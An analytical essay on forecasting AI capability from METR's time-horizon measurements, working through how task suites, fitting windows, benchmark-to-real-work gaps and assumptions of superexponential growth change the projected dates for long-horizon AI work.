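New models changed the estimate only slightly when METR kept the tasks and the starting year the same. The models of 2025 lowered it from 212 days to 196. Those of February 2026 lowered the estimate from 2023 onwards from 131 days to 123. *AGI Progress Journal* lists a much bigger drop for that update, from 165 days to 123, but 165 is the figure for the old tasks. About 34 of those 43 days came from the change of suite. (METR's log of updates, in METR's online tracker, also records a correction to its curve-fitting in March 2026, so the February figures are provisional.)

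New tasks had a larger effect, shortening the doubling time by about a fifth, both for models from 2023 onwards and for models from 2024 onwards. They lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised them for new ones, and level errors that differ in this way between old and new models also cause errors in the growth rate. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. On the old tasks, the horizon doubled 4.7 times in the 29 months between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, or once every 6.2 months. On the new tasks, it doubled 5.9 times, or once every 4.9 months.

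METR thinks the added tasks probably covered a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new estimate of 131 days lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the enlarged suite kept 155 of the original 170.

The trend line's starting year affects the estimated doubling time most. On the old tasks, moving it from 2019 to 2024 cut the doubling time from 196 days to 109 without any new measurements. On the enlarged suite, the same change cut it from 196 days to 89. (METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 196-day figure for the enlarged suite combines old and new measurements.) From a 40-hour horizon, the enlarged-suite fits starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 reach a one-work-year horizon in 36, 24 and 16 months respectively.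 ErnestScribbler's adjustments to the human times had a far smaller effect.

Some of the apparent speed-up might come from the scale itself, because Nguyen and Fithian found that the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes is unusually easy to climb. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1 had reached 39 minutes by the end of 2024, so a trend line that starts in 2023 or 2024 begins with this easy stretch. But horizons kept growing quickly above it. On the enlarged suite, they rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

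### Fitting a slope to a few models

That last figure comes from only two models, and METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Over the same nine months, the doubling time would be 6 months using the 170-minute estimate and 2.5 months using the 729-minute estimate. Forecasters use more models to reduce the effect of any single measurement.

The usual method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. With x for a model's release date, y for its horizon in doublings (the base-2 logarithm), and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

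slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)².

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the models. The slope comes out in doublings a year, and dividing 12 by it gives the doubling time in months. Because the formula multiplies each model's y by its distance from the middle date, the oldest and newest models have the most influence. If the points typically miss the line by s doublings, the typical error in the slope is

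s / √Σ(x − x̄)².

A longer window reduces the error in the growth rate because it includes more models and spreads their release dates further apart. If models come out at a steady rate, halving the window nearly triples the standard error of the growth rate.

Suppose a record-setting model appears every three months, its measured horizon is typically off by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4), and the true doubling time is always 3.6 months. The table shows the range that would contain the fitted doubling time in 95% of cases.

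| Window | Models | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 25 | 3.5 to 3.7 months |
| 2 years | 9 | 3.1 to 4.3 months |
| 1 year | 5 | 2.6 to 5.8 months |
| 6 months | 3 | 1.9 to 24 months |

Under these assumptions, a growth rate estimated from six months of data is close to useless. In February 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* fitted a six-month window of METR's data and got a doubling time of 45.5 days, or about 260-fold growth a year. At that pace, the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 770 hours by November, but the leading models had reached about 40 hours by then.

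The example understates the problem in one respect, because it gives every model the same measurement error. METR's intervals are widest for the newest models, which have the most influence on the slope. Forecasters also tend to fit only the models that set records, and a model is more likely to set a record if measurement error raised its estimate. If this inflates recent records more than old ones, the fitted line will be too steep. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the capabilities they track are "getting harder to measure".

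A trend fitted over a long window gives a poor estimate of the current growth rate if the pace has changed. Suppose horizons double every 7 months for five years and every 3.5 months in the sixth. If models are released at a steady rate throughout, a line fitted to all six years has a doubling time of 6.5 months, only slightly shorter than before the change.

The fitted line would also end at less than half of the latest models' true horizon, because a straight line cannot follow an upward bend. Starting a forecast from the trend line protects against a lucky result for one model, but it makes the starting point too low when growth really speeds up. If the forecaster also takes the slope from the long line, the slope is too low as well, and both errors make the forecast too late.

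### The same trend in benchmark scores

A different measure can help to show whether the pace really changed in 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their method now underlies the ECI. It gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores through

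expected score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. The calculation uses neither release dates nor human completion times.

The best models gained 0.55 points a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To turn points into hours, Ho and colleagues compared capability with METR's time horizons and found that

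time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The fit was fairly good, with capability accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A gain of 0.55 points a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of "around 5 months" in their main text and about 4 in a footnote. The footnote matches their formula, which gives 5 months at the bottom of the interval, 0.45 points a year, and 3.4 months at the top.

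They then extended the trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval matches calendar weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks. GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 2.65. Adding three years of growth at 0.45 points a year and applying the formula gives 440 hours, or 2.6 calendar weeks. Growth at 0.67 points a year gives about 5,000 hours, or 30 calendar weeks. In working time, the interval runs from 11 weeks to two and a half years. The central growth rate gives about 1,330 hours, or 8 months of work. That is 8 calendar weeks, not the reported 17.

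In this calculation, the whole interval comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. After three years, the difference between 0.45 and 0.67 points a year becomes an elevenfold difference in the time horizon, or a difference of about 14 months in when the horizon reaches a given length. Errors in GPT-5's score or in the conversion to hours would widen the interval.

When Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 points a year before it and 0.689 after. On their conversion, the doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. The average of 0.55 points a year describes neither period well, and the later rate lies outside its 95% interval. If the later rate continued, the horizon in October 2028 would be about three work-years. METR's intervals have the same limitation. Its estimated doubling time of 89 days for models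 from 2024 onwards lies outside the interval of 107 to 161 days for models from 2023 onwards. Each interval is calculated for one window of data, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which window to use.

The evidence for the bend is suggestive. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data. With moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of cases where nothing had changed. In the real data, the bend was a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of their twofold criterion. Growth in METR's horizons sped up at about the same time on a different set of tests, which makes the bend more convincing. However, the two measures cover many of the same models, so a few unusually strong releases could have affected both.

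### Choosing a starting year

The best argument for starting in 2019 is that the recent pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* makes this argument even though its headline figure is the recent pace, a doubling about every 3.5 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when AI companies would no longer be able to expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) so quickly. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every 7 months. If the 7-month pace then returned, every later threshold would be reached about two years earlier than it would have been without the fast period. A forecaster who kept extrapolating the fast pace would be further off with each new doubling.

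Some readers of the post saw signs that the slowdown had begun. One commented that the 80% horizons had returned to their earlier slope after o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Another suggested that measurement noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons.

The argument for fitting the trend only to data from 2024 onward is that earlier models may be a poor guide to how fast AI improves now. When METR published such a fit in January 2026, it covered only two years. It would now cover almost three, so noise is a weaker objection than it was.

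The year since Opus 4.5 offers a rough test. That model had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. METR's three doubling times for the enlarged suite would have taken the horizon to these lengths by November 2026:

- 19 hours with the line from 2019;
- 36 hours with the line from 2023;
- 90 hours with the line from 2024.

Faisal's figure of 40 hours is closest to the line from 2023. Cotra had also calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and AI passed that level early. But we can't tell from this test which line is right, because METR used different tasks for its measurements at the two ends of the year, and Opus 4.5's interval is wide enough that either of the other lines could also come close to 40 hours. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 170 minutes, the line from 2024 gives 48 hours, and if it was 729 minutes, the line from 2019 gives 43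 hours.

For thresholds up to about one work-year, a trend line fitted to data from 2023 or 2024 onward seems the better choice. Growth could return to its earlier, slower pace, but that would make little difference over five or six doublings unless it happened almost immediately. Over ten or more doublings, the forecast holds only if the recent pace lasts at least three years, so the slower estimates deserve more weight.

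Even a trend line fitted to data since 2024 may now be averaging over another change in the growth rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR found AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, and reports a wide interval for the estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's public time horizons show no such jump so far. They grew from 5.3 hours to 40 in a year, which is a doubling every 4.1 months, no faster than the pace of 2025. If horizons did start to double every 1.8 months, a time horizon of one work-year would be 10 months away instead of 20, and a trend line fitted to data since 2024 would take many months to show the change.

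## When the measure and real work grow at different speeds

A trend line that fits METR's tasks perfectly can still give the wrong date for a capability threshold in real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack, so AI systems tend to have shorter time horizons on real work than on the benchmark. The effect on a forecast depends on whether the ratio between the two horizons stays the same.

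A constant ratio is a level error. If real-work horizons are always a tenth of benchmark horizons, both double at the same pace, and a forecaster who uses the benchmark is early by 3.32 doubling times at every threshold. A growing ratio adds a rate error, because it means that real work takes longer to double than the benchmark does. If the benchmark's doubling time is B months and that of real work is R months, the ratio itself doubles every

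1 / (1/B − 1/R) months.

If the benchmark measure doubles every 3.6 months and the real-work measure doubles every 7 months, the ratio between them doubles every 7.4 months. A tenfold gap would become about thirtyfold within a year.

Better analysis of the benchmark cannot reveal this error. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but all of them used METR's own tasks. Finding out whether the gap is growing requires measuring real work on at least two dates, as OpenAI did in 2026.

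### Success rates on delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an AI agent classified the tasks that OpenAI's research staff had given to coding agents and judged whether each had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably favours work whose results are easy to check.

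A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), extended the figures to October. The figures include only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
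| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the September report, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention, so counting those tasks as successes would more than double the success rate. In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. That claim is compatible with the frequent interventions because the goal allows for human direction.

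These success rates allow a rough estimate of the real-work time horizon. METR's success curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the steepness β, and two success rates are enough to solve for both. With each band's geometric midpoint as its task length (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
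| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon grew so slowly because the fitted curve became flatter, with β falling from 1.0 to 0.66. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the flatter curve implies that they still fail a fair number of short ones. However, the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest band in the data, so small changes in the results can shift them a lot. If October's success rate on 4–8 hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, with a doubling time of under 8 months. A worse result gives a longer horizon here, much as better results shortened Opus 4.6's horizon in Barry's test. The 50% horizon would change by only five minutes.

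The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that changes in what researchers delegate could also explain some of the rise. EconoTimes gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. If researchers had delegated only this kind of coding in March, and by October delegated 39% monitoring and 61% coding, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

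The true shift was surely smaller than that, but it did go in this direction, since OpenAI found a notable increase in agents' monitoring work between January and August. Delegation can also hide progress. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder problems, and two problems that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running old and new agents on one fixed sample of tasks, although that sample would be a benchmark too.

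### How Naam built his ratios

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in practice. His ratios are the estimated horizon divided by the horizon inside each company, both at 80% success.

| Source of the estimated horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
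|---|---|---|
| ECI score, matched to the company's model | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI score of the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

None of the estimated horizons is a METR measurement. The *AI 2027* figures come from a scenario written in 2025, so those ratios test an old forecast. The others were estimated by converting an ECI score into hours, as Ho and colleagues did.

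The ratio rises from 33 to 133 because it compares a different model, not because the gap quadrupled over time. The September estimate for the best models is 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the two-band calculation. If Naam used the same internal horizons for his model-matched ratios, the companies' own models would have estimated horizons of 6 to 7 hours. The best models' horizon would then be about four times as long, which would account for the whole difference.

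The 26.7 hours also look too high. METR's 80% horizons have usually been a quarter to a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so 26.7 hours at 80% would mean more than 100 hours at 50%. Faisal reports that on METR's newer tasks, the leading models reached about 40 hours at 50% in November, which would be roughly 8 to 10 hours at 80%. That is 40 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At 50% success, the gap is about 18-fold (40 hours against 2 hours 13 minutes).

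Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted. The two-band calculation also gives slow growth at 80%, but a difference of two percentage points can overturn that result. The gap shows little sign of widening at 50% success. METR's public horizons went from 12 hours in February to about 40 in November, doubling every 5.2 months, while OpenAI's internal horizon doubled about every 5 months. This comparison is also rough, because Opus 4.6's estimate has a wide interval and METR changed its tasks.

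### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from readers: the ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the delegated tasks might be impossible.

Replacing the ECI with METR's own measurements shrinks the largest gap by about two-thirds but still leaves a gap of at least 40-fold at 80% success.

If Anthropic is far ahead, the 133-fold ratio is misleading, because it compares the best models from any company with the work of OpenAI's agents. The 33-fold ratio avoids this problem by using each company's own models. Naam explains that he used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, an omission he calls irresponsible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR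 found most informative. Anthropic has published one relevant figure, the share of its own AI research and development that Claude led, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI notes that "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings. Real work at Anthropic therefore seems to have changed quickly, but nobody can convert this share into a time horizon.

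Impossible tasks could distort the 80% horizon more than anything else. Researchers sometimes ask for things no one could deliver, such as a fix for a bug that lies in another team's system. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks at every length are like this. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With β at 1, this reduces its 80% horizon from one-quarter to one-sixteenth of its 50% horizon on possible tasks. The 80% horizon becomes four times shorter, while the 50% horizon becomes only 30% shorter. If more than 20% of tasks at every length are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

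A constant share of impossible tasks would also slow the measured growth in reliability, because it would cap the success rate. For these reasons, the 50% figures are a better guide than the 80% figures to whether real work keeps up with the benchmark. An employer who needs reliable work still has reason to care about the 80% figures, or about a much higher success rate.

### The cost in months and years

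A constant 133-fold gap amounts to about 7.06 extra doublings (log2(133)). By the level-error formula, it delays the forecast date by about 25 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and by about 7 years if they double every 12 months.

| Constant gap | Delay at a 3.6-month doubling time | Delay at a 7-month doubling time | Delay at a 12-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-fold | 15 months | 29 months | 50 months |
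| 33-fold | 18 months | 35 months | 61 months |
| 133-fold | 25 months | 49 months | 85 months |
| 177-fold | 27 months | 52 months | 90 months |

A gap between the benchmark and real work delays the forecast date much more if it widens than if it stays constant. Taking the 26.7-hour estimate at face value and extrapolating the benchmark at 3.6 months per doubling gives a wait of about 10 months until AI can do a work-month of 167 hours with 80% reliability. If the real-work horizon is 133 times shorter, or 12 minutes, and grows equally fast, the wait is 35 months. If it doubles only once a year, the 9.7 doublings from 12 minutes to 167 hours take nearly ten years, even if the benchmark stays exactly on trend.

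Even the constant-gap calculation relies on an untested part of the scale. For AI to do a month of real work at that gap, its benchmark horizon would have to reach 133 work-months, or about 11 years, which is far longer than any of METR's tasks.

The delay applies only if the threshold is about unsupervised work. A forecast of when AI will double programmers' speed doesn't need this correction if the forecaster measures the speed-up on the job, where people already step in when an agent goes wrong.

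### Tasks that need judgement

OpenAI's classifier could judge only tasks with a clear outcome. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks where success is a matter of opinion. One was the evaluation-design task, in which the models produced nothing that METR's staff could use. Newsroom America reports that in another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

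The likely cause is the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and a computer can check a program or a proof far more easily than a choice of research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. It found no similar acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to rule it out.

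This is the best reason to expect the gap to widen, but it doesn't measure the widening. When no AI-designed evaluation is useful, the success rate is zero, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale or used to calculate a doubling time. The first useful evaluation could be six months or ten years away. Forecasters would need a graded score, such as how often experts prefer an AI's design to a colleague's, collected over several generations of models.

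Evidence from inside the companies is limited but suggestive. In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. METR (2026), summarising its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, considered the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but still thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development.

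### When equal ratios are not equal steps

All these calculations count doublings and treat each one as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Their main model gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. METR's method in effect assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty, but their model does not make this assumption.

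Their models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a variant of METR's method on all 12 scores used, mostly because they gave better estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. In these models, a system's horizon is the task length at which difficulty matches its ability. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon over that range.

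The reverse could happen on longer tasks. If each doubling beyond 40 hours added twice as much difficulty as before, doublings would take 7.2 months instead of 3.6, even if AI ability kept growing at today's pace. A work-year horizon would then be about 41 months away instead of 20.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities directly, without converting them into human time, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The two series almost coincided (R² was 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), so METR's straight line is close to a straight line in ability too. This weakens the suggestion that the easy stretch exaggerated the speed-up since 2023, because METR's published figures barely reflect that stretch. But it also means the figures may be closer to an ability score labelled in hours than to true horizons, which makes it harder to say where on the chart a month of work belongs.

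In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that an ability score solves the problem. He argues that AI capability has no interval scale, which is a scale whose units are the same size everywhere, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. If hours of time horizon were such a scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, because it added almost 7 hours to a horizon that had taken the whole history of AI to reach 5.3 hours. Taking logarithms avoids this absurd conclusion, but nothing about capability itself requires that choice. The ECI has the same weakness, because its spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that its designers assume for every benchmark, and other curves can fit the scores equally well.

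Test designers choose tasks that separate the models available at the time. If their habits change, progress can appear to speed up or slow down. Lewis suggests this could explain why both the ECI and METR's horizons accelerated in 2024. If so, the two measures support each other less than they seem to.

His argument seriously weakens claims about how much better one model is than another, but it weakens forecast dates less. Nobody knows whether a child learns as much in the third year of school as in the tenth, but a parent can predict when the child will reach the tenth year, because each takes a year. Similarly, a forecast needs a threshold that someone can locate on the scale and a regular pace along it, but the steps don't have to represent equal gains in ability. A forecast date also depends on the ordering of models, which is fairly robust. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty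 on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI on a set of mathematical programming problems, fitted two differently shaped success curves and got nearly the same rankings and similar horizons from both. The school comparison doesn't hold for the future pace, because many children have already finished the tenth year and no AI has crossed the part of the scale that lies ahead.

Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by measuring how many months real work lags behind the measure. OpenAI's agents reached a 50% horizon of 51 minutes on delegated work in March 2026, about 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes on METR's tasks. They reached 2 hours 13 minutes in October, about 14 months after GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. On METR's enlarged suite, where GPT-5 has a longer horizon, the second lag is nearer 16 months. At 80% success, the lag grew from roughly 14 months to 19.

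These delays are differences between dates, so calculating them doesn't require assuming that all doublings are equally hard. If METR's trend reaches a work-month in mid-2027 and the delay at 50% success stays at 14 to 16 months, agents would reach a 50% success rate on a month of delegated research in the second half of 2028. If the delay keeps growing, as the less certain figures for 80% success suggest, the date would be later.

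## When the growth rate itself changes

The calculations so far assume a constant doubling time, even where a forecaster misjudges it. But AI that speeds up AI research would shorten each doubling, and a shortage of computing power would lengthen it. These changes hardly matter over a few doublings, but over ten or more they can move a forecast date by years or mean that AI never reaches the threshold.

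### Three paths over ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d) months,

or simply n × T if d is exactly 1. The table starts from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 and a first doubling of 3.6 months. It compares steady growth with doublings that get 10% shorter each time (d = 0.9) or 10% longer (d = 1.1).

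| Doublings | Horizon reached | Each 10% shorter | Constant | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 hours | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 1,280 hours | 15 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| 10 | 20 work-years | 23 months | 36 months | 57 months |
| 20 | 21,000 work-years | 32 months | 72 months | 206 months |

A work-year horizon is 5.6 doublings away, and the three paths reach it in about 16, 20 and 26 months.

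Growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last is called superexponential. On the shortening path, the doublings take less than 3.6 / (1 − 0.9), or 36 months, in total, however many there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 36 months, when steady growth completes its tenth doubling. On the lengthening path, the horizon still passes every threshold eventually, but the tenth doubling takes 8.5 months, compared with 1.4 months on the shortening path.

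The rule that a tenfold error in today's value moves the date by about a year holds only for steady growth. The error adds 3.32 doublings at the end of the wait, so its effect on the date depends on how long doublings take by then. If the estimate of today's horizon is ten times too high and the threshold is ten doublings away, the forecast is 4 months early if doubling times are shrinking, 12 months early if they are constant, and 35 months early if they are growing.

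If growth has a ceiling, even a small level error can determine whether AI ever reaches a threshold. Suppose horizons follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at 200 hours, and that they are now at 40 hours and currently growing at a rate of one doubling per 3.6 months. AI then reaches a work-month of 167 hours in about 12 months, instead of 7 with steady growth. But if all the measured horizons are 25% too high, the true ceiling is 160 hours and AI never reaches 167. With steady growth, the same error would delay the date by five weeks.

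### Why the horizon might become infinite

Steady exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, so if an AI system ever has one, growth must have become faster than exponential beforehand. The AI Futures Project defends the idea of an infinite horizon in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), mostly in sections by Eli Lifland.

An AI system can have an infinite 80% horizon without unlimited ability, because the scale measures tasks by how long people take to do them. The system only has to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that people can do, however long those tasks are. Lifland also requires it to work as fast as a person and to use no more than a proportionate share of computing power.

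Lifland sees three possibilities for an AI with better planning skills than people. Its success rate might rise with task length, because longer tasks come with more time and computing power. The rate might fall but level off above 80%. Or it might drop below 80% only on extremely long tasks, making the horizon huge but finite. He considers this last case the least likely.

To test the idea, he imagines human programmers sped up a hundredfold, who could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary programmer takes to make one. If the attempts are independent and the programmers can tell when they have succeeded, a 1.6% chance of success per attempt gives an 80% chance overall. Both conditions are doubtful for long projects, where one bad assumption at the start can spoil every attempt and success may be hard to recognise.

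Lifland also argues that long projects depend on planning, splitting work into parts, and noticing mistakes, which are skills people reuse at every level of a project. Improving them should therefore help with all long tasks at once. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which has to be acquired piece by piece. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 might then be much easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

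Neither argument establishes when growth speeds up. Lifland considers it conceivable that horizons will grow at a steady pace until shortly before the infinite-horizon system arrives, but he expects a more gradual change. Based on his own programming experience, he thinks the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, which is about where the leading models are now.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

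The original *AI 2027* forecasting model, from April 2025, gave superexponential growth a 45% weight and set d at 0.9. It applied d to effective compute, so each doubling of the horizon needed 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last. The forecast dates therefore also depended on how fast effective compute grew.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal argued that the model lacked a strong conceptual basis, had not been validated against existing data, and so was unfit to guide decisions. The AI Futures Project answered that people have to plan around some view of the future, and that combining intuition with a model is better than using intuition alone.

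One of titotal's objections was that the date when the horizon becomes infinite did not depend on today's horizon. The horizon becomes infinite after T / (1 − d) months, and that formula doesn't include the starting value. With T at 3.6 and d at 0.9, the wait is 36 months whether today's AI can handle 40-hour tasks or 40-nanosecond ones.

Lifland replied that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is. Weaker AI would be on an earlier, slower part of the curve, so anyone who lowers today's horizon should also lengthen today's doubling time. In the example, a horizon ten times shorter would go with a doubling time of 5.1 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 51 months instead of 36. This reply works well for a hypothetical world with weaker AI but less well for measurement error, because if METR's horizons are all ten times too high, the observed doubling time is still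 3.6 months.

titotal also found that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards. The AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Fixing the bug delayed the median date of a superhuman coder, an AI better at programming than a company's best engineer, by nine months. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project paid titotal $500.

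The three-path example can also be run backwards. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, 44 months before November 2026. Going from 4 minutes to 40 hours takes 9.2 doublings. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, those past doublings would have taken 33 months under steady growth, 44 months with a d of 0.95, and 59 months with a d of 0.9. The actual figure was 44 months, which mildly favours superexponential growth. However, this comparison relies on two measurements from different sets of tasks, and a single change of pace in 2024 could produce the same result.

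The speed of the last doublings is another difficulty. With d at 0.9, the horizon grows from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about two months. titotal asked what could cause such a jump, since companies could hardly add much computing power, data or staff that quickly. Lifland's argument about planning skills is a partial answer, because an AI that can run a project of 1,000 work-years may need little more skill to run a longer one.

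After the exchange, Lifland thinks the 45% weight on superexponential growth was too low, although he conceded that the original reasoning was underdeveloped. To choose a new d, he first estimated how hard various doublings would be, then worked out the values of d his estimates implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave 0.93, and comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted the past poorly.

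Small differences in d have large effects on the forecast date. The table again starts from 40 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time, but the threshold is now 125 work-years, which is 12.6 doublings above the start.

| d | Wait for a 125-work-year horizon | Wait for an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 months | 18 months |
| 0.9 | 26 months | 36 months |
| 0.95 | 34 months | 72 months |
| 1 | 45 months | never |
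| 1.05 | 61 months | never |
| 1.1 | 84 months | never |
| 1.2 | 161 months | never |

In his January note for METR, Kwa points out that this one parameter, which the AI Futures Project calls the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move its model's forecast for Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. He adds that there is little data on the parameter.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data support a plateau as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that speeds up until its inflection point and then levels off, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far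 in the future.

The two teams measured error differently. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. Overestimating a two-second horizon by a factor of ten is an error of 18 seconds, while missing a two-hour horizon by a tenth is an error of 12 minutes. By Ge and colleagues' measure, the sigmoid had an error of 27 and METR's exponential had an error of 340, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

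The fitted sigmoid has since proved wrong. The curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling is below about 4.6 hours, or about 7 hours on METR's enlarged suite. The leading models reached about 40 hours in November 2026.

Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the ability of the basic language model and one for reasoning, which companies began to train for explicitly with o1 in 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology improves quickly as the previous one levels off. When the latest technology levels off, growth stops unless there is another breakthrough.

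The fit put the inflection points in November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when a 7-month doubling time would have given a horizon of five to seven hours. Both parts were then past their midpoints, so each could at most double and their product could at most quadruple, to less than 30 hours. The leading models have passed this limit too, although METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

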